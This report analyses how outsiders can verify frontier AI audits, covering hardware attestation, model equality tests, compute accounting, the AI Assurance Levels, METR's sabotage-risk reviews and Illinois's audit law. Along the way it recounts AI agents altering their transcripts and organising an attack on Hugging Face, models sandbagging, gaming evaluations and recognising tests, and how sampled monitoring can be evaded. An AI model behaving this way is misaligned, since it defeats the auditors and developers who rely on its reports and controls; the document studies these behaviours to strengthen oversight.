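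Enclaves on AI chips add much less overhead. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran another small Llama model on an H100 and found that the enclave reduced throughput by 15% with one request at a time, but by less than 3% with 64 at once. A busy service would be closer to the second figure. Google has described serving Gemini in protected hardware at millions of queries per second, though at launch it relied on an outside auditor's review of the design and left fuller attestation for later. Overhead is therefore a weak reason not to attest a small model. Large models need many chips working together, and the 2026 pilot used only one.

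A more basic difficulty is deciding what to hash. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that WhatsApp's AI service, which runs in enclaves, loaded some settings after the chip had taken the hash. A malicious insider at Meta, which owns WhatsApp, could have used those settings to load harmful code, and the attestation would have looked normal.

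The hash could likewise leave out an AI model's instructions, filters or list of tools. Including them would solve this, but then even a harmless edit would change the hash. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings lapse automatically when their key assumptions no longer hold. A changed hash could trigger that lapse, but somebody would still have to judge whether the change was a corrected spelling mistake or a missing filter.

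### Comparing a service with a reference model

If a company offers no attestation, outsiders can compare its service's answers with those of a reference copy. The answers can't be expected to match exactly, because models generate text partly at random. Even when Cai and colleagues set models to always output the most likely next token, none of a commercial service's answers exactly matched those from their own copy in 100 tries.

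Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared the overall pattern of answers instead. Suppose an auditor sends 25 prompts to a service, ten times each, and does the same with the reference model, keeping the first 50 tokens of every answer. The auditor then takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token. In this invented example, two reference answers agree at 6 positions on average, two answers from the service agree at 7, and one of each agree at 5.5. The discrepancy is

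6 + 7 − 2 × 5.5 = 2.

If the models were the same, mixed pairs would agree about as often as the others, and the discrepancy would be close to zero. To test whether a discrepancy of 2 could be due to chance, the auditor randomly splits the answers to each prompt into two groups and recalculates the discrepancy, repeating this 1,000 times. If only 4 of these random splits give a discrepancy of 2 or more, identical models would produce such a result about 0.4% of the time, and the auditor can reasonably conclude that the service differs from the audited model.

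With this number of answers and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test detected compressed and watermarked models a median of 77.4% of the time in simulations. If an auditor tested 90 services, 30 of which used altered models, the test would flag about 23 of the altered services and 3 of the unaltered ones. About 7 of the 64 services that passed would be altered.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied a stricter version of this check to 31 commercial services offering Llama models and found that the answers from 11 of them did not match the weights Meta had published. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, fewer than one mismatch would be expected by chance. The services have changed since, but the study showed that an outsider could run such a check for less than a dollar. It did not show that the companies behind the 11 services were dishonest, because a software error can also change the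 answers.

Later methods are cheap enough to run continuously. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 services every hour for over four months, recorded the probabilities the models gave possible next tokens, and found 37 suspected changes. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, hourly testing would cost $0.14 a year with this method and $146 with the earlier one. However, only 23% of the services they could reach on one large marketplace revealed these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses services that return only text.

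An auditor of a closed model has no copy of it to compare with the service, but could save the service's answers on the day of the audit and use them as the reference. This works best if the company isn't trying to cheat. Cai and colleagues found that when a service took only 20% of its answers from a compressed model, the test did no better than chance at detecting it. A dishonest company could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model.

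*CertClaim* (2026) points out that existing tests compare a service with one reference configuration, so an honest company that makes an ordinary change of settings can appear to have substituted its model. The tests may also miss a change that matters for safety. For example, a filter that acts only on questions about dangerous viruses doesn't affect the answer to "x", so an auditor checking whether the filter is still there has to send requests that it should block.

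### Proving the computation

A company could also prove mathematically that an answer came from particular weights. It publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a hash, and attaches a zero-knowledge proof to each answer. Anyone can use the proof to check that those weights produce that answer, without seeing the weights. Users don't need to trust a chip manufacturer, but the company must cooperate, the mathematics and software must be sound, and somebody must confirm that the commitment matches the audited model.

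The obstacle is the computing time each proof takes. According to Gao and colleagues, an early system took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image-recognition model. Chauvin and colleagues report that zkLLM, a 2024 system for language models, takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards. At five minutes per answer, proving 10,000 test answers would take one machine about 35 days. Proving every answer from a service with 100 million requests a day would take about 350,000 machines running continuously.

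Spot checks would be more practical. The company would record all its answers, and the auditor would then choose some at random and ask for proofs. By the rule of three, if 1% of the answers came from another model, 300 checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Those checks would take about 25 hours at the same speed. But a company that used another model for only one answer in a million would almost certainly escape detection.

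### Accounting for computing power

None of these methods would reveal a model the company has not mentioned. Accounting for computing power might, because training a large model occupies many chips for weeks. An auditor calculates how much computing the company's chips could have done, subtracts the work the company has explained, and asks about the rest.

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, which provide 72 million chip-hours in 30 days, and its records account for 65 million. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations per second, the missing 7 million hours amount to about 10²⁵ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of training data, so this would be enough to train a model with 100 billion weights on about 17 trillion tokens. The gap might also be idle time or careless record-keeping, but the auditor can ask the company to explain the missing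 hours.

This method assumes that the auditor knows about all the chips, including rented ones, and that the records describe the work truthfully. A company could label a training run as customer traffic. Electricity bills and chip invoices provide a partial check because other companies produce them, but they cannot show what the chips were computing. Accounting is also too coarse to detect fine-tuning, which takes far less computing than training from scratch and can remove a model's refusals.

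The 2020 proposal for verifiable claims recommended security features for AI chips and better measurement of computing power. The two would work well together, since a record of computations signed by the chip would be harder to dispute than a company's spreadsheet.

### What a valid signature leaves open

Attestation can prove that a test ran as stated, but not that the test was good. A chip can sign the result of a five-question test as well as that of a thorough one, and a model can sandbag, or deliberately underperform, even when the test runs inside a secure enclave.

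Secrecy can make an audit worse if it keeps the auditor from reading the model's answers. The researcher who caught the models Anthropic had trained to sabotage did so by reading their worst conversations, which an auditor could not do in *Attestable Audits*, where the enclave releases only a single overall score. The 2026 pilot avoided this problem because AVERI's staff could decrypt and judge the answers. An auditor should probably insist on this access even if it makes the legal agreement harder to negotiate.

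Trask and colleagues suggest that enclaves could one day help contain models that tamper with their own tests, because the software's hash would no longer match and the enclave would stop. That would have been useful against the OpenAI agents that altered their transcripts. But the enclaves Trask and colleagues describe hash software as it loads, so catching a later change would require repeated checks while the model runs.

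A company could also test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. The same paper cites a finding that one leading developer tried 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, and published the top scorer. Each of those scores could have had a valid signature. A public log would expose the practice only if it recorded every attempt.

Attestation also cannot prove that no other model exists. A company could serve the audited model to every customer, with valid signatures, while its own staff used a stronger one that no outsider had seen. Ruling that out requires computing records, interviews and access to the company's internal systems. Brundage and colleagues think the two highest assurance levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, are not yet feasible, partly because they depend on tools like these.

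Most of the tools also require the developer's cooperation. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). An enclave could not have made Anthropic take part, though it could have protected both sides' secrets.

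## Grading how much an audit can establish: the AI Assurance Levels

A company can call its model independently assessed whether the assessors spent a few days with the public product or three months in the company's offices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish such cases. Each level describes how much confidence an audit supports and which mistakes the auditor still cannot rule out.

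### What the auditors examine

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four kinds of risk. The first is intentional misuse, which includes cyberattacks, fraud and weapons. The second is unintended system behaviour, which covers accidents, including a model escaping human control. The third is information security, which covers the theft of weights or user data and the sabotage of models. The fourth is "emergent social phenomena", which are harms that develop through people's interactions with AI systems, such as emotional dependence or psychosis.

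They compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. The list covered every incident except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or did little harm, such as a machine-learning book with invented citations. It therefore fits past harms well, though past incidents are a weak guide to catastrophes that have not happened yet.

The list leaves out structural risks, such as people losing skills they hand over to AI, or power cuts doing more damage because the whole economy depends on AI. Brundage and colleagues concentrate on harms that an auditor can link directly to what one company did or failed to do. This focus excludes less than it seems, because auditors would also examine how the company makes decisions. In the Uber case, they could have found the disabled brake but done little about the competition behind it.

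Open-weight models such as gpt-oss also mostly fall outside the proposal, which deals largely with how to give auditors access that the public lacks.

### Right about a part, wrong about the company

An auditor can describe one system accurately and still be wrong about the company's overall risk. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

Portfolio blindness means examining the best-known or best-behaved system and overlooking the others. A large developer has test versions, custom versions for particular customers and internal tools with broader permissions than any public product. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so even a perfect audit of ChatGPT would not have covered that model.

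Changes to a system's configuration over time lead to the same kind of error. An auditor who had certified only the weights of xAI's chatbot Grok would have had no reason to withdraw the certificate when somebody changed Grok's instructions in 2025.

Parts of a system that are safe on their own can also be unsafe together. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI ran its agents separately and let them use a shared software repository. Neither arrangement looks dangerous alone, but together they allowed hundreds of agents to exchange messages and organise. Assessing a part in isolation can also overstate risk, since a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk behind strong controls.

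The last error is a mismatch between security boundaries. A company may protect its public service with logins, usage limits and abuse monitoring, but leave exposed the servers that store its model weights. An auditor who tests only the service will find good security, even though the weights are easy to steal. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies.

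To avoid these errors, auditors would examine a company's models, its computing hardware and its decision-making together.

### The four levels

The table summarises the levels. Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain. The last row gives their expectations in January 2026.

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
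| Access | Requests to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; chain of thought; a few internal documents; written statements from the company | Some internals of key systems; samples of training data and logs; computing records; full safety arguments; interviews across departments | All models, training data and relevant staff; continuous access to internal messages about safety | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs and inspections of buildings at short notice |
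| Methods | Private tests for dangerous capabilities; limited red-teaming; a review of documents | Repeating some of the company's own tests; extensive red-teaming; checking for sandbagging and that the audited model is the one in use | Automated monitoring of models and computing; reviewing major decisions as the company makes them | Hardware attestation; several independent teams; attacks on the verification tools themselves |
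| Can detect | Dangers that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Negligence; selective reporting; policies that staff ignore, in the areas examined | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| Cannot detect | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered chips | Entirely new ways to evade checks; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
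| Cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | About $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Expected readiness | Already possible | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

The main divide is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Auditors at the two lower levels look for mistakes and carelessness, and assume the company is not actively deceiving them. At the two higher levels, they also try to catch fraud. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and could, for example, help the United States and China verify an agreement on AI safety, since each would expect the other to cheat if it could.

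Auditors can draw broader conclusions at higher levels. At AAL-1, an auditor might test a system for three weeks and report no evidence that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-3, the auditor might confirm that the company has done no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, such as those whose models are within three months of the best.

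The two lower levels depend on the company's honesty, which doesn't prevent agents from altering records, as they did in the Hugging Face case. Brundage and colleagues expected this problem, but wrote in January that models were at least a few months away from sophisticated attempts to undermine an audit. The alterations in July were crude, which is consistent with that estimate. Still, auditors should probably ask for logs that agents cannot change even in AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits.

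### The readiness dates so far

AAL-2 is behind schedule, and as of early December 2026 no published audit appears to have met it in full, though METR has met parts of it. METR's Frontier Risk Report covered only one month. Its later work at Anthropic was close to AAL-2 in depth, but it estimated how much AI was speeding up research and did not assess whether Anthropic's safety practices worked. Strictly, nobody can complete an AAL-2 audit yet, because it requires accredited auditors and no accreditation programme exists.

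Brundage and colleagues made the date for AAL-2 depend on better protection for trade secrets and more standardised methods. The double-blind tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in August helped with protecting trade secrets, but only for a small model on one chip. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the next milestone is testing on a cluster of chips, which the largest models need. It also reports that AVERI gave its findings to Google in confidence, so the public has no audit result to rely on.

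AAL-3 requires full access to every model and years of monitoring, so early 2027 now looks much too soon for it. The nearest step is Anthropic's decision in October to give a METR team "employee-like access". Brundage and colleagues had suggested something similar, modelled on the officials US regulators station in the largest banks and nuclear power plants. Embedding auditors requires no new cryptography, but the auditors have to be trustworthy, and a company can limit what they see.

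### Certificates that lapse

An auditor who is always present can notice when an earlier finding no longer applies, but other people need the certificate to show this. Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the products through which people use the model. If one of these changed enough to affect the conclusion (a material change), the certificate would be flagged or drop to a lower level until an auditor had reviewed it. A simpler certificate could instead expire on a fixed date.

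They would also check more often the things that change faster. Auditors might examine a company's safety culture and decision-making once or twice a year. Each training run, release or incident would trigger its own review. Software would continuously monitor filters, tools and the model's behaviour, because a company can change these within hours.

The hard part is deciding which changes are material. Suppose a company makes 20 changes a week and 1% of them are material. The chance that none of the first 69 is material is

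0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 50%.

The company makes that many changes in about three and a half weeks, so an annual certificate would more likely than not be out of date within a month. But an auditor who reviewed every change would look at 1,040 a year to find about ten that mattered. Accountants can set a threshold in money, but nobody has agreed how much a model's behaviour has to change before an auditor should look again. Until there is an agreed threshold, the company will mostly decide what to report. It wants to catch changes that accidentally make its product worse, but it also has a reason to call an awkward change minor.

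### The argument for deeper access

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues for giving auditors deeper access. An auditor with the weights can retrain the model, and can also calculate which changes to an input make a harmful answer more likely, instead of searching by trial and error. The paper also argues that auditors should see information about how the developer built and tested the model. It says companies could allow much of this without handing over the weights, by letting auditors run their tools through a controlled interface.

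*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gave auditors and companies a vocabulary for audit arrangements that separates access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed. Time is often the tightest limit. For example, UK AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

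The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. To fill this gap, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels and matched them to phrases in the Code.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might be suitable | Phrase in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk | "best practice" |
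| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capability | "the state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the results | "more innovative" |

The match with the Code is the researchers' own interpretation, which they expect to change as practice improves. The access level numbers are also easy to confuse with the AALs, which grade the confidence an audit supports instead of the access the auditor had. For example, Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as black-box, although it includes the raw scores for possible next words, which Charnock and colleagues count as grey-box. The longest evaluations in the access taxonomy last over 20 business days, which is still short for an AAL-2 audit. A certificate should therefore state the level, what the auditor saw and for how long.

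Charnock and colleagues expect deeper access to reduce missed dangers and false alarms. The British sandbagging game and *AuditBench* support this more strongly for access that lets auditors retrain a model than for access that lets them interpret its activations.

Apollo wants auditors to examine the training run too. According to MINT Research, it fears that a model might show signs of deception partway through training and later learn to hide them. Auditors would look at earlier versions of the model, the training data and the developer's response to each warning sign. Apollo tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from one training run. In one scenario, an earlier version did whatever would score well, against the developer's wishes, 40% of the time, and a later version did so 87% of the time. So a tendency can change greatly during training, although this example doesn't show a model learning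 to hide one.

### Grading METR's reviews of Anthropic

Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* among the first AAL-1 audits. In that report, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that Anthropic's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. They argued that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable on long tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex ones, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

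METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low. METR had about ten weeks, an unredacted copy of the report and Anthropic's answers to a list of assumptions. In one answer, Anthropic indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can make the chain of thought misleading. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report.

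METR relied on Anthropic for much of the rest. It could not directly verify the company's estimates of the increase in effective computing power from earlier models to Opus 4. It had permission to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but interviewed only one before publication. If one in ten knowledgeable employees could have pointed out an error, interviewing one of them at random would have had a 10% chance of finding it. Fifteen interviews would have had a 79% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁵). These figures assume frank answers and random selection, but some interview candidates were volunteers who had responded to an open call from Anthropic.

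The next year METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, completing its first draft in two weeks. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it found significant problems with the reasoning behind three of Anthropic's four main claims. METR was unsure about one of them, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's tests, partly because the model might recognise when it was being tested.

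METR also criticised the evidence that Opus 4.6 was not too capable. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could soon be made to replace an entry-level researcher. Five had originally thought this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them. Even without pressure, the survey measured only opinion, and METR thought better tests of the model's limits were still feasible.

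METR was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An auditor working before release would not have that evidence.

This second review would probably also rate AAL-1. To reach AAL-2, METR would need to draw its conclusions mainly from evidence it had gathered itself, for example by:

- interviewing staff across safety, security, policy and product teams;
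- repeating a sample of Anthropic's tests;
- comparing the company's computing estimates with its records, and its statements about training with the logs;
- confirming that the model it examined was the one in use.

Repeating the tests would be particularly useful. Anthropic told METR privately that its own experiments on hidden side tasks had methodological problems, which had probably made the model look more capable, and so more dangerous, than it was. Even so, METR became slightly more concerned that other experiments contained undetected errors.

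An AAL-2 audit would also have to examine how the safeguards work in practice. Monitoring covered about 10% of Claude Code use, and METR recommended raising this to nearly 100%. If the monitor checks a random tenth of sessions, an agent that misbehaves in five of them has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of escaping detection, even if the monitor catches all misbehavior in the sessions it checks.

Better review terms would help too. For the second review, Anthropic could veto publication for any reason, though METR made only one small edit to protect confidential information. METR wants to limit this power to redactions in future. METR does let readers see how a company's replies change its findings. After Anthropic revised its report, METR dropped two significant and six minor criticisms but published both versions of the review, and METR (2026) directs readers to the earlier one. In May, METR (2026)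 again published two versions when it reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated research.

### What an auditor could check in OpenAI's safety cases

*Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, a LessWrong commentary, said that with the 2025 report a developer had for the first time made something like a safety case for a model. In November 2026 OpenAI added safety cases to its own procedures. It announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that a model must pass one review before moving from research to staff use and another before release. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, after a research model gained limited internet access.

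Some of the safeguards in the same announcement are specific enough to test. OpenAI states that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. An auditor could pick jobs at random, order halts without warning and time them. If 60 halts were tested and all worked in time, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 5%. The test would not cover jobs missing from the central system's records, so the auditor would also have to compare those records with what the chips were running.

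OpenAI also states that frontier training has no live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the containment. An auditor could try to break out of the containment, and could also create a harmless weakness to see whether the models report it. If a model didn't report the weakness, it might have missed it or chosen to hide it, but either way OpenAI could not rely on its reports.

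To assess the reviews themselves, an auditor could check whether staff completed a safety case before the decision it was meant to inform, who could reject it, and whether those people had ever rejected one. At AAL-2, auditors verify most or all aspects of a company's safety cases. They can do this only if the company shares their full text and the supporting evidence, since a published summary could leave out the weakest assumption.

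### Costs, leaks and missing standards

An audit costs little for a company that spends billions on computing, but the price could deter a small developer. Staff time may be scarcer than money, because employees have to set up secure access and answer the auditors' questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a single contact person to reduce this work. An audit firm that earned $500,000 could be sued for much more if a critical report lowered the company's share price, so it might refuse to examine the riskiest systems. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice, provided that victims can still hold someone responsible.

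Deeper access also creates more opportunities for leaks. Raw scores can reveal a model's size and parts of its design, and an auditor who learns how to get past a company's filters has information that criminals would want. Auditors who work for several companies might accidentally pass on secrets. Companies can reduce these risks with temporary accounts, activity logs and supervised reading rooms, as other industries do. They can also divide the sensitive material among several auditors, but then no auditor sees the whole company, which makes an abstraction error more likely.

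The lack of agreed standards is a more serious objection. Few existing rules set out how safe a frontier AI company has to be, so auditors often have to measure a company against its own policies, and a company with weak policies could pass easily. Detailed rules also have drawbacks, because companies may learn to satisfy only the wording, and models change faster than committees can revise it. Brundage and colleagues recommend broad, lasting goals with methods that auditors can update. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, as the PCAOB does in finance. That seems sensible, but until such a body exists, broad goals give auditors more room to excuse a client.

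### High assurance about an unsafe company

An AAL grades how much an audit can establish, not how safe the audited company is. An auditor could establish with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor, while a much safer company has only an AAL-1 audit. Customers who see "AAL-3" in an advertisement may easily mistake it for a safety rating. To prevent this, a company should be allowed to publish the level only with the audit's conclusion and scope.

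The levels may not measure confidence very well either. They mostly specify what goes into an audit, such as months of work, access and interviews, and nobody has measured how many serious problems each kind of audit finds. Suppose that one company in five has such a problem and that auditors never raise a false alarm. If the auditors would catch a problem with probability *d*, the chance that a company has one despite a clean audit is

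0.2 × (1 − *d*) / [0.2 × (1 − *d*) + 0.8].

If AAL-1 audits catch 30% of problems, a clean result lowers the chance that a system has a problem from 20% to about 15%. If AAL-3 audits catch 90%, a clean result lowers that chance to about 2%. These detection rates are invented, and if the true rates were closer together, the more expensive audit would add much less assurance.

Researchers could estimate the rates by extending auditing games from models to companies. With senior managers' agreement, a company could plant a few harmless faults, such as a filter switched off on one product or a training run missing from the records, and see which ones the auditors found. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second team repeat an audit with the same access, which would show whether auditors reach the same conclusions. A repeat audit would not reveal faults that both teams missed, so companies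 would still need to plant faults.

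## Laws and pledges that require outside auditors

Outside reviews of frontier AI have mostly been voluntary. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require regular audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). In September six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that also calls for outside auditors. In both cases, the company chooses and pays the auditor.

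### Which companies Illinois covers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits only of "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates. At six operations per weight for each token, a model with 500 billion weights would reach the threshold after training on about 33 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a company cannot stay under the limit by splitting the training into stages.

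Both conditions leave gaps. A well-funded start-up with nothing to sell could train a very capable model without needing an audit, though it would still have to publish some basic facts about the model and report serious incidents. A small model trained on a larger model's answers might also be dangerous, even though its own training used far less computing power.

The act deals with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

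- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

This definition covers some misuse and some accidents. But its second item appears to exclude cyberattacks in which a criminal closely directs the model, although hacking skill is one of the capabilities developers test most. The definition also excludes harm that builds up through many small incidents, such as fraud against thousands of people.

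The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A large developer must hire an auditor every year starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports could appear well into 2028 or later.

### A company's own rules as the standard

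The auditor checks whether the company has complied with one section of the act. That section requires a large developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protection of unreleased weights and the risks of using models inside the company. The section also requires a report on each new model and prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

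The Illinois General Assembly let companies set their own thresholds. Suppose one company promises to restrict any model that scores above 50% on a test of biological knowledge, another sets its limit at 90%, and both build a model that scores 70%. If the first company adds its restrictions a month late, its auditor may have to report a violation. The second company can release its model without restrictions and get a clean report.

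The penalties encourage developers to promise little. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation, but writing a weak framework breaks no rule. Publishing the frameworks creates some pressure to promise more, because outsiders can compare them and a developer must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

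The act also requires a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the rules. This assessment could be the most valuable part of the audit, because it might reveal a problem like Uber's disabled brake.

Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier AI has no equivalent of the standards for auditing company accounts. One auditor might spend two weeks reading policies while another spends six months testing models, and both could reasonably claim to have met the requirement.

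The maximum penalty for skipping a first audit is $1 million. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at the second of their four assurance levels would cost about the same, so a company could break even by ignoring the law once. The higher penalty for later violations and the bad publicity probably matter more, though a company that earns billions could easily afford either penalty. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect the penalties.

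### What the auditor and the state can see

The act gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including the unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act. The company may require the auditor to read confidential material on the company's premises and may forbid copying or taking notes.

The act does not mention running the models or interviewing staff. An auditor could argue that a model and its logs are "materials", and the company could reply that a check on compliance needs only documents. Documents can show that staff carried out the test promised in the framework, but an auditor would probably need to use the model to find out whether that test would have caught a dangerous capability.

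The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It can remove trade secrets, anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and anything another law requires it to withhold. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. These rules are better than the terms of METR's first Frontier Risk Report, under which companies could remove some details without notice.

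The state may see no more than the public, however, because the company sends the redacted report to the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency. If either asks for access, the act provides for a redacted version. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public-records requests, so lawmakers apparently expected the state to obtain some, perhaps through a lawsuit. But the act gives officials no simple way to check whether a company has called an embarrassing finding a trade secret.

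The report must name the people who carried out the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe their methods and the kind of information they reviewed, so readers should at least be able to tell whether the auditor tested anything or only read documents.

Separately from the audits, developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but most of the definition covers only incidents that involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI could have argued that it did not have to report the attack.

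### Certifying a system, checking a company or licensing an auditor

Other states have started by working out how to oversee auditors. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on several of the measures, describes three laws from 2026 in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. California's SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups to set standards and procedures for "independent verification organisations", private bodies that audit AI. AB 1405 creates a state registry and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license auditors, and a bill could follow in early 2027.

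California's frontier AI law, SB 53, does not require audits, and neither does New York's RAISE Act. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, describes the idea behind SB 53. Because companies have most of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their own methods of managing risk and to disclose the evidence, and it gives public bodies the power to check their claims. The report predicts that California will need a stronger system for evaluating AI.

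| Measure | What it requires | What it approves or checks |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly audit of each large developer | The company's compliance, including with its own framework |
| California SB 813 | Standards and procedures for auditing bodies | How auditors should work |
| California AB 1405 | Registration of auditors | Who may carry out an audit |
| Virginia HB 797 | A study of licensing | Nothing yet |
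| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Disclosure by developers | No audit, though officials can enforce the rules |

An aircraft's type certificate certifies that its design is safe, but none of these laws provides for an equivalent certificate for AI models. The nearest equivalent is AIUC-1, a private certification for AI agents that involves technical tests and quarterly retesting. Its organisers have combined it with an established type of audit of a company's security controls.

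Certifying a frontier model would require agreement on what it is for and how safe it has to be, so states have chosen easier tasks. Illinois requires audits but has not set standards for them, while California has begun to develop standards but does not require audits. Neither approach is worth much alone, because a registered auditor can still do a poor audit if the standards are weak, and good standards achieve little if no company has to hire an auditor. The two approaches may combine if Illinois developers choose auditors who follow California's standards, once those exist.

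State lawmakers are using a voluntary risk-management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, as a baseline, according to the Transparency Coalition. NIST released the framework, which covers AI in general, in 2023 and is still updating it. Auditors can use it to organise their work, but it does not specify how hard they should try to get a model to help with a weapon.

CDT warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. This could happen, for example, if a clean audit gave a company a defence in court against people its model had harmed. Illinois avoided this because its act adds to companies' duties under other laws rather than replacing them. The risk may return when other states or Congress look for something to offer companies in exchange for accepting audits.

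Federal rules could also replace the Illinois audits. The act lets a developer comply with a federal law or guidance document instead, but only if the state has designated that law or document as suitable. To qualify, it must, among other things, require incident reports and outside audits that are at least roughly as strict as those in the act. The White House accord would probably not qualify, because its commitments do not include reporting incidents.

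### Outside evaluators in the European code

The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold, carries this risk. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way for developers to meet the rules. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined to in 2025, but the company still has to comply with the act.

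Signatories agree to test their models themselves and to have independent outside evaluators test them too. The evaluators need expertise in the risk in question, experience testing models and good information security, and they must agree to protect confidential information. The developer must give them enough access, information and time. It may not store or analyse their test questions without permission, which helps keep the questions secret for tests of the next model.

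The code lets a developer go without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer looked early and could not find anyone qualified, for example after a public call that stayed open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a company may be able to qualify for it by offering little money or unattractive terms.

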